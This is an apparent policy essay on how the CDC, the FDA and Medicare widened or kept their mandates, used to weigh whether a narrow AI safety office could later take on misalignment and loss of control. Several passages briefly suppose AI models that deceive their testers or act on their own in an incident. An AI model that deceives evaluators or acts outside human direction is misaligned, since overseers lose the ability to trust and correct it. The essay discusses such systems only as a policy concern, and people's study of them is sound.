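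Until then the centre might easily have closed. Emory University gave land for a headquarters in 1947, but construction did not start for more than a decade. The leaders of the Public Health Service cared more about the fast-growing National Institutes of Health, which carries out and funds medical research. Congress was slow to pay for buildings, but it was more sympathetic to the centre's requests than the service or the government's budget office was. Etheridge credits the emergencies of 1955 and 1957 with saving the centre.

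### How the later programmes arrived

From 1957, the CDC grew mainly by taking over programmes others had started. Most of the dates and figures below come from Thacker and colleagues.

| Year | What the CDC took on or set up | Staff and budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Communicable diseases other than tuberculosis and venereal disease | About 400 staff, $1.2 million |
| 1957 | Venereal disease programme | |
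| 1960 | Tuberculosis programme | More than 1,000 staff, $20 million |
| 1967 | Foreign Quarantine Service | $45 million by the end of the decade |
| 1972 | National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health | |
| 1983 | Branch for the study of violence | |
| 1986–88 | Smoking office, national health statistics, centre for chronic disease | About $1 billion by the end of the decade |
| 1992 | Centre for injury prevention | More than $3 billion by 2000 |

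Consumer prices rose about ninefold between 1946 and 2000, so the CDC's budget grew nearly three-hundredfold in real terms. By 2012 the agency had more than 14,000 employees in 54 countries.

The venereal disease programme was larger and older than the CDC, which absorbed it. Its grants to the states gave health departments across the country a reason to want the CDC to prosper. The CDC also inherited the programme's Tuskegee study, in which government researchers had since 1932 observed Black men with syphilis without treating them. The study continued under the CDC until the public learned of it in 1972.

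Some programmes changed purpose after they moved to the CDC. The Foreign Quarantine Service, one of the most prestigious parts of the Public Health Service, had inspected travellers at ports and airports. CDC managers decided that watching for outbreaks overseas worked better than inspecting travellers, and reassigned many of the inspectors' positions.

Langmuir's branch also expanded its work without waiting for a transfer. *Epidemiology and Public Health at CDC* dates the agency's first work on chronic disease to a 1961 study of leukaemia cases in Niles, Illinois. Langmuir added a family planning activity in 1963 and a register of birth defects in Atlanta in 1967. None of these concerned an infection shown to spread, but his staff were used to investigating unexplained clusters of cases.

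### Testing the causes

Accounts of the CDC's rise offer several explanations, and they are not equally good.

Supporters of the narrow-first strategy tend to stress transferable skills, because the readiness argument depends on them. The malaria office's skills did carry over to typhus, since its insecticide, crews and links with state health departments were useful against both diseases. But engineers who could drain a swamp had no particular expertise against syphilis or polio. The skill that applied to all these diseases was surveillance, which the agency acquired in 1949 by hiring epidemiologists under Langmuir. The original office contributed only a payroll, a building and the goodwill of the states. An AI office that began by screening orders for synthetic DNA might likewise need to hire people with quite different training before it could do anything useful about misaligned systems.

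In 1946 the agency probably could not have survived without a patron above it. It was due to close by default, and Mountin had the rank to propose an alternative and influence with the Surgeon General. Winkelstein, Reingold and Popovic (2006), in *Alex Langmuir and CDC*, accept the description of Mountin as the agency's administrative father, though they consider Langmuir arguably its most influential leader on infectious disease. When Mountin died in 1952, the CDC's future was still uncertain and its parent agency had lost interest. Sympathetic members of Congress then began protecting it. The agency always needed a powerful supporter, though who filled that role changed.

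The disappearance of malaria gave staff a strong motive to look for other work, but not the means to take it on. Officials whose problem vanishes may just as easily lose their jobs, as most of the malaria office's staff were on course to do in 1945. This cause is also the least likely to recur with AI. The CDC had idle capacity, while a successful office defending against AI-enabled cyberattack would probably be overstretched. Its problem would be growing, and its managers would have every reason to spend each new dollar on the task they already had.

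The response to the fear of germ warfare is the most encouraging part of the CDC's history for advocates who want to start with an agreed danger. The government funded a corps of investigators to defend against biological weapons, and their methods worked on nearly anything, including contaminated vaccine, lead paint and tampons. This is close to what advocates of the narrow-first strategy hope for. It worked because Langmuir designed the corps for both purposes from the beginning. If he had trained 23 specialists in detecting anthrax, the United States would have been much less prepared to investigate the contaminated polio vaccine in 1955.

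*Giants on Clay Feet*, a comparison of public health laboratories in England, the United States and West Germany, stresses the bargaining behind the CDC's expansion. The young agency had to persuade Congress, the Public Health Service and the states to fund its work and hand over responsibilities. It did so by offering advice, laboratory services and quick help during outbreaks. State officials could see the benefits, and they kept control of their own health departments.

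### A small office in a service with general authority

All of these causes operated inside the Public Health Service, which was already allowed to deal with disease in general. The service grew out of a system of hospitals founded in 1798 for merchant seamen. During the nineteenth century, according to the CDC's account of its roots, it took on national quarantine, the medical inspection of immigrants, and the control of diseases that spread between states. The Public Health Service Act of 1944 confirmed its broad authority to do research and to make rules against the spread of communicable disease.

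The malaria office was one project of this service. When the office took over typhus work in 1945, nobody had to persuade legislators that the federal government should fight typhus, because it already did. The same was true of venereal disease, tuberculosis and foreign quarantine, which federal officials were handling before the CDC took them over. These transfers greatly enlarged the agency without expanding the government's authority.

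Historians differ on how the centre was founded. Thacker and colleagues write that legislation created it and directed it to work with state health departments on communicable disease. The CDC's own histories describe a decision by the Public Health Service. If a specific law created the centre, the first step counts partly as layering, though the permission was general in either case.

Later additions depended more on Congress. It created the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health in 1970, and the government then moved the institute to the CDC, which is layering followed by a transfer. Purely internal conversion therefore explains the CDC's growth best in its first twenty-five years or so, when it dealt mostly with infections and with unexplained illnesses that seemed to need epidemiologists.

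The distinction affects how easily an AI body can widen its mission. Suppose a legislature gives a new regulator power over companies that sell synthetic DNA or over AI models that can help design a pathogen. The regulator cannot decide on its own to inspect a company for signs that its model deceives its testers. The company could object in court and would probably win, because the law limits the regulator to the subjects it names. An office in a department with broad authority over technology or national security has much more freedom, since its superiors can give it new work by memorandum. CAISI is this second kind of office, because it sits inside a general standards agency.

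General authority makes it easier for officials to widen an agency's mission if they already want to, but it doesn't widen the mission by itself. The Public Health Service had such authority for decades without building a national centre for epidemics, and its leaders came close to neglecting the one they had. Advocates who accept this point might therefore care less about which danger a new body starts with than about where in the government it sits.

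### Wide subjects and few powers

The CDC came to deal with almost every cause of illness and death, but it acquired little power to tell anyone what to do. Its founders meant it to serve the states by giving practical help when asked. In 1950 the association of state health officials and the American Public Health Association agreed that the CDC should take the lead in defining which diseases doctors ought to report, but even there its influence depended on agreement among professionals.

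Two disputes with companies around 1980 show how this worked. CDC staff concluded that children who took aspirin during influenza or chickenpox ran a higher risk of Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness. Aspirin makers attacked the finding, but the CDC stood by its advice that parents avoid the drug. Reye's cases fell noticeably over the next few years. In the same period, CDC investigators linked an outbreak of toxic shock syndrome to Rely, a Procter & Gamble tampon, and the company voluntarily withdrew it. In both cases the agency published evidence and relied on parents, doctors and executives concerned about bad publicity to act, without ordering anything.

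There are exceptions. A law of the late 1960s gave the CDC authority to license laboratories that test specimens across state lines, and the quarantine service brought some power over travellers. But the agency lost when it tried to stretch a general power into a new field. In September 2020 it used its old authority over diseases that spread between states to stop landlords from evicting tenants during the Covid-19 pandemic. The Supreme Court blocked the order in August 2021. The majority noted that the law listed measures such as fumigation and the destruction of infected animals, and concluded that Congress would have to clearly authorize anything so far-reaching.

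Broad oversight includes the authority to stop a company. An AI body that widened as the CDC did might study every kind of harm, publish alarming findings and advise other departments well, but it could not halt a training run. The CDC's own lack of such power may be one reason it widened so easily, because a state or a company has much less reason to fight an adviser than a regulator. If so, advocates can't expect a body with enforcement powers to widen as easily. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency most often compared with the CDC on enforcement, got its powers from Congress.

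Publishing can still influence AI companies because, like Procter & Gamble, they have competitors, customers and courts to worry about. The method works best when a company can give up one product at moderate cost. Persuading a company to abandon its most valuable model with an official report would be much harder.

### Who ended malaria

The CDC's early reputation rested on having beaten malaria, and Global Health Chronicles attributes the agency's creation to the success of its wartime predecessor. Historians doubt that the predecessor deserves most of the credit for defeating the disease.

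The malaria office's own reports show why the matter is hard to settle. Malaria was already at a low point in 1942, and the programme's stated purpose was to keep it there. There were too few cases to judge the programme by, so staff counted mosquitoes instead. In 1942 they considered control satisfactory at about 92% of the places they protected, and in 1945 the worst mosquito counts inside the protected zones were a third or less of those outside. These figures show that the crews killed mosquitoes, but not how many soldiers would have caught malaria without the programme.

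The later figures raise a similar problem. CDC's *The History of Malaria, an Ancient Disease* gives 15,000 reported cases in 1947 and 2,000 in 1950, and treats the disease as eliminated by 1951, after the spraying campaign. Langmuir's surveillance suggested that it had ended much earlier. Many of the reported cases were probably other fevers or infections from abroad. In 1944 and 1945, the malaria office had found that an apparent rise in malaria disappeared once its staff subtracted the cases caught overseas.

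Other factors also reduced malaria. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal body that built dams, had controlled mosquitoes along its reservoirs since the 1930s by varying the water level and using insecticide. Malaria affected 30% of people in its region in 1933 and hardly any by 1947. The medical historian Margaret Humphreys, whose work Little summarises, attributes much of the decline to social change. Malaria flourished among poor, badly nourished people who lived in draughty houses near breeding grounds and could not get effective medicine. Many of them moved away, and others got better housing and treatment. She finds it hard to know whether the DDT campaign would have succeeded without that migration.

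A narrow office against AI-assisted bioweapons would have the same trouble proving its worth, since a year might pass without an attack for reasons unrelated to its work. But that might not stop it from growing. The malaria office's contribution was uncertain too, and its successor still grew. Legislators rewarded a body that had been visibly busy while malaria disappeared, before historians had worked out who was responsible.

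### Hindsight and delay

Nobody founded the malaria office as a stepping stone. The Public Health Service wanted to protect soldiers and war workers, and expected to close the office after the war. Popovic and Snider (2006) write in *60 Years of Progress* that Mountin, who was assigned to set up the office, quickly saw how its work for the states could become the foundation for something larger. But they were CDC officials marking an anniversary, and people writing on such occasions tend to credit founders with foresight. On the most generous reading, one senior official saw an opportunity soon after the work began and took it when the war ended.

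This makes the CDC a weaker precedent than it first appears. Mountin set up the malaria office for a wartime job and gave it a permanent successor when it would otherwise have closed, so he did not have to plan a broader agency from the start and then see the plan through. He also had no hidden aim to expose. The office's staff argued for a permanent centre in a report to their superiors after the narrow job was over, so Samin's worry about lawmakers who feel tricked hardly arises.

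Using the CDC as an example also introduces selection bias, because the CDC is famous because it widened its mission. The government set up many temporary offices during the war and closed a good number of them, but few people write histories of the closed ones. To estimate how likely a narrow AI body is to widen its mission, we would need to look at all the wartime offices, including those that closed on schedule.

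The CDC also took a long time to widen its mission. Counting from 1942, the malaria office added typhus after three years, and its successor covered most communicable diseases after four. Work on chronic disease started after nineteen years, the occupational safety institute arrived after thirty, and the injury centre after fifty. The early steps were quick enough to matter for AI, but they stayed closest to the original task. The move from infections to accidents and violence, which more closely resembles the move from misuse to misalignment, took half a century.

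### Attempts to narrow the mission

Etheridge observed in 1996 that the CDC's original agenda was uncontroversial, because hardly anyone objected to the pursuit of germs, but that its later programmes were often tied to political and social disputes.

CDC researchers and the scientists they funded had begun to treat shootings as a public health problem, and a CDC-funded study in 1993 found that people with a gun at home faced a higher risk of homicide there. The National Rifle Association campaigned to close the injury centre. In 1996 Congress kept the centre but barred it from spending money "to advocate or promote gun control". Legislators also redirected $2.6 million, the amount the centre had spent on firearm research the year before. The ban, known as the Dickey Amendment, did not forbid research, but CDC managers largely stopped funding firearm research for more than twenty years because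 they did not want to risk the rest of the budget. Congress stated in 2018 that the agency could do such research, and for the 2020 financial year it provided $25 million, shared between the CDC and the National Institutes of Health.

One sentence in a spending bill was therefore enough to close off a subject that officials had spent more than a decade bringing into the agency's work. An AI office would face the same kind of pressure, and the companies it watched would have more money for lobbying than the gun lobby did.

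The 2025 attempt was much broader. That March the Department of Health and Human Services, the CDC's parent, announced that it would cut about 2,400 jobs at the agency. The department described this as a return to the CDC's "core mission", which it defined as preparing for and responding to epidemics and outbreaks. It also planned to move the occupational safety institute into a new Administration for a Healthy America. In May the White House asked Congress to cut about $3.6 billion from the CDC and to eliminate its centres for chronic disease and injury.

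The plan succeeded only in part. In July a federal judge in Rhode Island ordered the department to halt some of the layoffs. Early in 2026 Congress passed a budget that gave the CDC about $9.2 billion, close to the previous year's figure, and kept funding the centres the White House had proposed to close. But many employees had already left, and an agency cannot quickly rebuild a team of specialists.

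The CDC's official core mission is itself the result of earlier expansions. In 1942 the core mission was to kill mosquitoes within a mile of a camp. The agency took on outbreak investigation under Langmuir and began preparing for a biological attack during the Korean War. A government that wants to shrink an agency can choose which period of its past to restore, and in 2025 officials chose roughly the CDC of the 1950s. A future government could likewise return an AI institute to its original work on cyberattacks and bioweapons and call its work on loss of control a distraction.

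The CDC had some protection against this because its additions no longer depended only on its managers' decisions. Congress had written several programmes into law and funded them each year, and state health departments depended on the grants. An administration can drop a programme by memorandum if it was added that way. An AI body that widened its mission by internal decision alone would be safest in its first years if its managers quickly found legislators and outside beneficiaries who would object to losing the new work.

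## How legislatures widen a mandate after a disaster: the FDA

The CDC's managers widened its mission largely by their own decisions, and the agency never gained much power to give orders. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a good deal of that power. A company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until FDA reviewers accept its evidence that the medicine is safe and works. Congress built this authority over a century by adding new duties to the agency's old ones, a clear case of layering. Two of the most important additions each came soon after a disaster, when a reform bill was already before Congress.

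| Law | Harm beforehand | Main power added | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906, food and drugs | No reliable count | Ban on adulterated or mislabelled food and drugs | Years of campaigning by the government's chief chemist |
| 1938, food, drugs and cosmetics | About 100 deaths from one medicine | Review of new drugs for safety before sale | 5 years from the first bill |
| 1962, drugs | 8,000 to 10,000 birth defects worldwide, about 17 of them in the US | Proof that a drug works, and control of drug trials | 1 year from the bill, 3 from the first hearings |
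| 1976, medical devices | About 10,000 injuries in ten years, more than 700 of them fatal | Approval before sale for the riskiest devices | 14 years from the 1962 bill |
| 2009, tobacco | More than 400,000 deaths a year | Product standards and review of new tobacco products | 13 years from the FDA's own attempt |

### A law about labels

The 1906 law owed much to Harvey Washington Wiley, chief chemist of the Department of Agriculture. According to *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), *The Jungle*, Upton Sinclair's novel about Chicago's meatpacking plants, also eased its passage. Wiley thought his chemists would point out violations and companies would correct them. He didn't know what to do with the inspectors Congress gave him, according to Junod (2018) in *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*. One congressman called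 the law a "Trojan horse, with a bellyful of inspectors", so the suspicion that a modest law hides a larger plan dates back to the agency's beginning.

The law left large gaps. A company could sell an untested drug as long as it labelled the drug correctly. The FDA could not regulate advertising, so the seller of Crazy Water Crystals, a strong laxative, kept medical claims off the package and made them on the radio. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the ban on mislabelling did not cover false claims that a drug cured disease. Congress banned such claims a year later, but only if they were both false and fraudulent, so prosecutors had to prove intent to deceive. Under that rule a court acquitted the producer of Banbar, a weed extract sold as a treatment for diabetes.

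### Five years of a stalled bill

FDA staff had struggled with these gaps for years, but successive administrations ignored their complaints. Early in 1933, Walter Campbell, the agency's chief, discussed the law with Rexford Tugwell, the new assistant secretary of agriculture and an adviser to President Roosevelt. Junod writes that Campbell used a briefing on lead arsenate residues on fruit to explain the law's wider defects, but Cavers, in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, credits Tugwell with raising the question. The FDA soon had permission to draft a replacement.

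Cavers, a law professor who advised the drafters, says that most of the ideas in the bill came from the FDA, whose officials knew from experience where the old law failed. Senator Royal Copeland introduced the bill in June 1933 and later admitted that he had not read all of it. Drug makers, food companies, apple growers and publishers who depended on advertising opposed it. Cavers thought that some law would eventually pass and that the real struggle was over how weak it would be. In 1935 the Senate voted 44 to 29 to limit the FDA's power to seize a mislabelled product in many places at once. In 1936 the House voted 190 to 70 against giving the FDA any share in the control of advertising, preferring to leave it with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

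A federal law barred the FDA from spending public money to influence members of Congress, but its staff could put products on display. They assembled an exhibit of products the old law did not let the agency act against, including an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman and a tonic containing radium. A reporter named it the "American Chamber of Horrors". Ruth Lamb, the agency's education officer, used the name for a book that helped win over women's organisations. The general public heard little about the bill. According to Cavers, the *New York Times* put it on the front page only once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries.

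In September 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began shipping a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug that was effective against streptococcal infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze, and the company had checked only the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how nearly all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists searched for the drug by going through sales slips, tracking down salesmen and questioning grieving families. They recovered all but about six of 240 gallons. The rest killed 107 people by Junod's count, though Cavers, writing soon afterwards, could confirm only 73. Junod cites an estimate that the full 240 gallons could have killed more than 4,000.

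The FDA could seize the medicine only because the company had called it an elixir, which implied that it contained alcohol. If the label had said "solution", the agency would have had no charge to bring. Campbell publicized this absurdity and asked Congress for a law requiring medicines to be safe.

The stalled bill would not necessarily have prevented the deaths. Cavers points out that it would have given the FDA a better reason to seize the elixir once people were dying, but no version required anyone to show that a drug was safe before selling it. The drafters had kept the agency in its existing role of catching offenders afterwards. Cavers believed a general licensing system would have been politically impossible.

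After the deaths, Copeland and Representative Virgil Chapman introduced separate bills to control new drugs, and a House committee added Chapman's version to the old bill. Roosevelt signed the result in June 1938. The law's most important power, control over new drugs, was therefore one that its drafters had not asked for in 1933. It passed as part of their bill, which also provided authority over cosmetics and medical devices, enforceable food standards and a clear right to inspect factories.

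Despite public anger, the FDA did not get everything it wanted. In March 1938, about five months after the deaths, Congress passed a separate law that kept regulation of food and drug advertising with the FTC. Apple growers, who feared strict limits on insecticide residues, also won a new way to challenge some FDA rules in court, although negotiators softened it.

### Thalidomide and a bill about prices

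Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating the drug industry in 1959 because he thought its prices were too high. FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, an interview with the agency's historian John Swann, describes how a former drug executive surprised people at the hearings by saying that some products didn't work. Kefauver introduced a bill in 1961. The industry, the American Medical Association and many medical researchers opposed it, and the White House did not support it at first.

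Meanwhile, an American company had applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative used in more than 40 countries, sometimes for morning sickness. Under the 1938 law, an application took effect automatically unless the FDA objected within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer, found the evidence poor and sent the application back. She kept asking for more data, at one point because a British journal had reported nerve damage, and the company complained to her superiors. Late in 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia independently linked the drug to babies born with stunted or missing limbs.

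Few American newspapers took much notice until July 1962, when Kefauver's staff gave the story of Kelsey's refusal to the *Washington Post*. President Kennedy signed the bill in October. The FDA could now require proof that a drug worked, supervise trials more closely and control prescription drug advertising, a power Congress had denied it in 1938. The law also required patients in drug trials to give informed consent.

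The existing law had kept thalidomide off the American market, so the case was mainly evidence that safety review worked. But it exposed a weakness in the rules for trials, because the company had given the drug to more than 1,000 doctors, who passed it to between 15,000 and 20,000 patients. Kefauver had originally aimed to increase price competition, but according to *Orphans in the Market*, Congress removed most of the provisions meant to do so.

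### Medical devices and fourteen more years

The Kennedy administration had also sent Congress a bill on medical devices in 1962. In an interview quoted in MD+DI's *The Tragedy That Stalled Medical Device Regulation* (2023), Peter Barton Hutt, a former chief counsel of the FDA, said that Congress set the bill aside to concentrate on drugs and expected to return to it the next year. Congress did not pass a device law until 1976. A disaster can therefore delay reform in a related field by taking up the attention of legislators who handle both.

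The 1938 Act covered medical devices, but the FDA could act against a dangerous one only after it was on sale. As late as 1970, one professional in the agency's drug bureau handled all questions about devices. Officials then found two ways to pressure Congress.

The FDA first stretched the word "drug". In 1969 the Supreme Court agreed that a laboratory disc for testing bacteria against antibiotics was legally a drug, although it never touched a patient. Manufacturers then faced the possibility that the FDA would require full drug approval for other devices. The Institute of Medicine's *Legislative History of the Medical Device Amendments of 1976* (2010), which summarises a talk by Hutt, describes Congress as choosing between letting the agency classify whatever it liked as a drug and writing a proper law.

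Hutt and two commissioners then set up a bureau for devices, listed about 8,000 products on the market and began sorting them by risk, all before Congress had authorised any of it. They meant to force the House to act. Hutt then spent two months rewriting the bill with a House lawyer, a congressional aide and a representative of the drug manufacturers. The law divided devices into three classes and required approval before sale for the riskiest.

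Observers disagree about whether a disaster caused the 1976 law. Tarver (2026), in *Fifty Years of the Medical Device Amendments*, says that concern about the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured thousands of women, spurred interest. An older account in MD+DI says that no disaster produced the law as earlier disasters had produced the drug laws, because drafting was nearly finished when the Dalkon Shield controversy broke out. The dates partly fit both accounts. Hutt had a draft by 1972 and the Senate passed a bill in February 1974, but the House did not, and the 1975 hearings on the Dalkon Shield gave it a reason to do so.

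### What an existing agency adds to a disaster

Political scientists often say that new regulation follows a crisis, and *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* calls this a commonplace. Before Congress acted in 1938 and 1962, officials or investigators had documented a gap in the law, and a sponsor had then put a bill before Congress. A disaster drew attention to the subject, and Congress passed a revised version of the existing bill. Most of this work happened before the disaster, when few people outside the government and the industry were following it.

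Britain gives a rough idea of what happens without such preparation. It had no official review of drugs before sale when thalidomide injured hundreds of British children. Ministers set up a committee in 1963 that reviewed new drugs under a voluntary arrangement, and Parliament passed the Medicines Act in 1968. Congress passed its amendments about three months after the *Washington Post* story. The comparison overstates the FDA's part, since a Senate subcommittee produced Kefauver's bill and Congress was only amending a system that Britain had to create. But already having the FDA was itself an advantage, and the British case also shows that a disaster can produce a regulator where none existed.

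In 1937 the FDA's field staff could also say within weeks which product had killed people, how many bottles were missing and exactly which words of the law had prevented them from acting earlier. Without them, people might have given more weight to the account of Massengill's owner, who said that there had been no error in manufacture and that he felt no responsibility.

This is the best argument from the FDA's history for a narrow AI body. If an AI system caused a serious incident, perhaps a worse version of one of those in 2026, investigators with access to the company's records could establish whether a person had misused the system or it had acted on its own, and whether any existing rule had applied. Without such investigators, legislators would have to rely on the company and its critics, and might spend months arguing over the cause. This advantage depends on legal access to the records,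 which a body that only tests models at a company's invitation may not have.

Some critics of the FDA see the same history as a warning. *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, Reason's review of Daniel Carpenter's book *Reputation and Power*, describes officials who worked to exploit opportunities to expand their influence. That fairly describes Hutt's unauthorised bureau, though he was seeking a decision from Congress and got one. An AI office that openly collected arguments for its own expansion would invite similar criticism, and its opponents might cut its budget before any disaster happened.

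Disasters are also unpredictable, and legislators ignore many of them. Campbell complained in 1937 that people were still dying or going blind from dinitrophenol, a drug that had been on sale for several years. A government committee counted about 10,000 injuries from medical devices in 1970, and Congress took another six years to act. By contrast, the elixir's victims died within weeks, and all had taken one company's product. Harm that accumulates slowly, from many products, seems to move legislators much less. This would be a problem for the narrow-first strategy if AI caused thousands of small frauds and break-ins but no single catastrophe.

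A good agency may prevent the disaster that would have widened its mandate. Kelsey came close to doing this. American women suffered few thalidomide injuries because of her, and the 1962 law passed largely because other countries had fared worse and Kefauver's staff publicized it.

### How far the laws went beyond the last disaster

The strategy depends on lawmakers responding to one kind of disaster with protection against other kinds. If somebody used a chatbot to make a biological weapon, Congress might respond with strict rules on who may ask about pathogens and do nothing about AI systems that deceive their testers.

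The FDA's laws give this worry some support, because the harm that legislators had just seen determined the subject of the new requirements. In 1938, Congress responded to an untested medicine by requiring manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe. In 1962, after a drug disaster, it set devices aside and did not extend the bill to food or cosmetics.

Within that subject, however, legislatures sometimes went much further than the disaster required. Thalidomide was dangerous, so requiring drugs to be effective as well was not an obvious response. That rule passed because Kefauver's hearings had already made the case for it and his bill was available. The 1938 law covered cosmetics and deceptively packaged food, which had nothing to do with sulfanilamide, because those provisions were already in the bill that Congress passed in response to the deaths.

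The contents of the bill that was already drafted therefore mattered nearly as much as the disaster. A biological disaster would probably strengthen a bill limited to biological weapons without widening it. A bill about advanced AI models in general, with sections on access, testing and loss of control, could pass after the same disaster with some of the wider sections intact. Others might not survive, since Kefauver's lost price provisions show how easily a powerful industry can get the sections least relevant to the disaster removed.

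This favours combining the two approaches. The narrow body would document what goes wrong and keep records that survive a change of government, while advocates openly prepared the broad bill. The first FDA reformers did roughly this, enforcing a weak law while campaigning publicly for a stronger one.

### The tobacco shortcut

Congress is slow to act, so agencies are often tempted to find new power in an old law. In August 1996 the FDA announced that nicotine was a drug and that cigarettes were devices for delivering it. Both words were in the 1938 Act, and the agency had gathered evidence that manufacturers controlled nicotine levels to satisfy addicted customers. It banned sales to anyone under 18 and restricted advertising that reached children. The 1969 ruling on antibiotic discs gave the FDA some reason to hope that the courts would accept a broad reading of the Act.

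The tobacco companies sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled against the FDA, five to four, in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the majority, accepted that tobacco was an enormous threat to public health. But she read the 1938 Act as requiring the FDA to ban a product it had found so dangerous, whereas Congress had passed six laws since 1965 that regulated cigarettes on the assumption that they would stay on sale. FDA officials had also told Congress for decades that they had no authority over tobacco. She thought it unlikely that Congress had given the FDA a decision of such economic and political importance without saying so clearly. Justice Stephen Breyer argued in dissent that cigarettes fitted the statute's words and that its basic purpose was to protect health.

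Congress took nine years to override this ruling, compared with one year for the 1911 ruling. The Senate approved FDA authority over tobacco in 2004, but negotiators dropped it from the final bill. President Obama signed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in June 2009. No sudden disaster prompted the act. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, had come to support regulation, while smaller rivals complained that the law would protect its lead. The act required the FDA to reissue most of the 1996 rule and prohibited it from banning cigarettes or reducing nicotine to zero.

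The FDA's failed attempt to regulate tobacco without new legislation had some value, since Congress included the 1996 rule in the later law. But it delayed the agency's main protections for children by well over a decade, while tobacco was killing more Americans every year than any of the earlier disasters had.

### What the courts would allow now

The tobacco case was an early example of what lawyers now call the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected, six to three, an Environmental Protection Agency plan to cut emissions by moving electricity generation from coal to gas and renewables. It ruled that an agency claiming power over a matter of great economic and political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress, and that a vague or seldom used phrase in an old statute is not enough. The Court had already used the same reasoning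 to block the CDC's ban on evictions.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) also affects smaller claims. It ended Chevron deference. For forty years, that doctrine had required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law even if they would have read it differently. Judges must now decide for themselves what the law means, though they may still consider the agency's expertise. The FDA lost the tobacco case while Chevron was in force, so an agency making a similar claim today would start from a weaker position.

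A regulator whose statute covered only biological threats would have little hope of defending an order to stop training a model that deceived its testers. Under *Loper Bright*, it could not ask judges to defer to its broader reading of the statute. If the order affected a large part of the industry, it would also need clear statutory authorization under *West Virginia*.

More recent rulings change this picture only slightly. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Court upheld a rule that applied a 1968 gun law to kits of parts that buyers could assemble at home, because it thought the law's words covered at least some of the kits. An agency can therefore extend an old law to a new technology if the text fits. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026), the Court held that a 1977 emergency law allowing the president to regulate imports did not let him impose tariffs. Three of the six justices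 in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, and the other three thought an ordinary reading was enough. After that ruling, there is less reason to expect judges to be generous whenever a government invokes national security, which is the most likely argument for stretching an AI law.

If a body has enforcement powers, it is safer to write permission to widen its mandate into the founding law. The 2009 tobacco act, for example, immediately covered cigarettes and a few other products, and let the FDA add other tobacco products by issuing a rule. In 2016 the agency used that clause to cover e-cigarettes, which barely had a market when the bill was drafted.

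A law on AI could similarly name biological and cyber threats and let the regulator add others that met a stated test, such as a risk of mass casualties. The Supreme Court upheld a broad grant of power to a different agency in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), so a clause with a reasonably definite test would have a good chance of surviving a legal challenge. But legislators would notice the clause, and allies who want only a biosecurity office would probably ask them to remove it.

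## How a narrow mission becomes fixed: Medicare, airport security and the list of dangerous pathogens

The CDC and the FDA ended up with far more to do than their founders planned. Many other public bodies keep their original scope, even when their founders wanted a wider one or the law allows it. Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, has admitted hardly any new groups since 1972. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) is responsible for every kind of transport but spends nearly all of its money on aviation. American officials control dangerous pathogens through a legal list, and their strongest powers cover only the pathogens on it. Other agencies close before anyone can widen their missions.

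### Medicare and the people it left out

President Harry Truman asked Congress in 1945 to provide health insurance for nearly everyone, and asked again after he won the 1948 election. He lost to a campaign led by the American Medical Association, which associated his plan with the Soviet Union, according to The Intercept's *Bernie Sanders Wants to Expand Medicare to Everybody* (2017). Reformers then looked for a group that Congress would find harder to refuse.

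They chose older people. According to the Social Security Administration's official history, the number of older Americans grew from 3 million in 1900 to 12 million in 1950. Two-thirds of them had incomes under $1,000 a year, and only one in eight had health insurance. Commercial insurers considered them bad risks, so the industry had little business to lose.

Robert Ball, who ran Social Security under Presidents Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon, wrote in *Health Affairs* in 1995 that he and the others who developed Medicare had all favoured insurance for everyone. They asked for cover for the elderly because it had the best chance of passing, and they expected it to be a first step, perhaps with children next. He admitted that the public record contained some explicit denials of this.

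Medicare's designers therefore did what Samin warns advocates against. The law still passed, partly because their opponents had never believed the denials. In 1961 Ronald Reagan, then an actor, warned in a recording for the doctors' association that insurance for the old was a way to bring in socialised medicine for everybody.

Congress passed Medicare in July 1965, after Johnson's landslide gave the Democrats large majorities. Coverage began a year later for about 19 million people. To soften opposition from doctors and hospitals, the sponsors accepted a clause that barred federal officials from controlling the practice of medicine. They also agreed to pay hospitals whatever reasonable costs the hospitals reported.

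In 1972 Congress extended Medicare to people who had drawn federal disability benefits for two years and to people of almost any age whose kidneys had failed. Dialysis, which cleans the blood by machine, could keep kidney patients alive, but few could afford it. In November 1971 a patient, Shep Glazer, underwent dialysis in front of a House committee. In September 1972 the Senate debated the kidney amendment for about half an hour and passed it by 52 votes to 3. Some supporters expected national insurance to arrive soon and saw the kidney programme as a stopgap or a trial run.

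That was the last time Congress added a large new group to Medicare. It later waived the two-year wait for people with ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and admitted people harmed by asbestos in Libby, Montana, but it has not done for any other disease what it did for kidney failure. It has more readily added benefits for people already in the programme, including hospice care in 1982 and prescription drugs in 2003. Plans for national health insurance failed under Nixon, Carter and Clinton. In December 2009 Senate Democrats dropped a proposal to let people aged 55 to 64 buy into Medicare because they could not hold every vote they needed.

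Medicare itself caused some of this. Before 1965, older people and their union allies were the most effective advocates of public insurance. Once they had it, they organised to defend it and had reason to be wary of reforms that might take money from it. Polls in 2010 found older people more hostile than younger adults to President Obama's health law, which paid for part of its new cover by slowing the growth of Medicare payments. The payment terms of 1965 did damage too. Hospital costs rose steeply after the programme began, and legislators who had worried about offending doctors began to worry about spending. A concession that helps win the first step can make the second more expensive.

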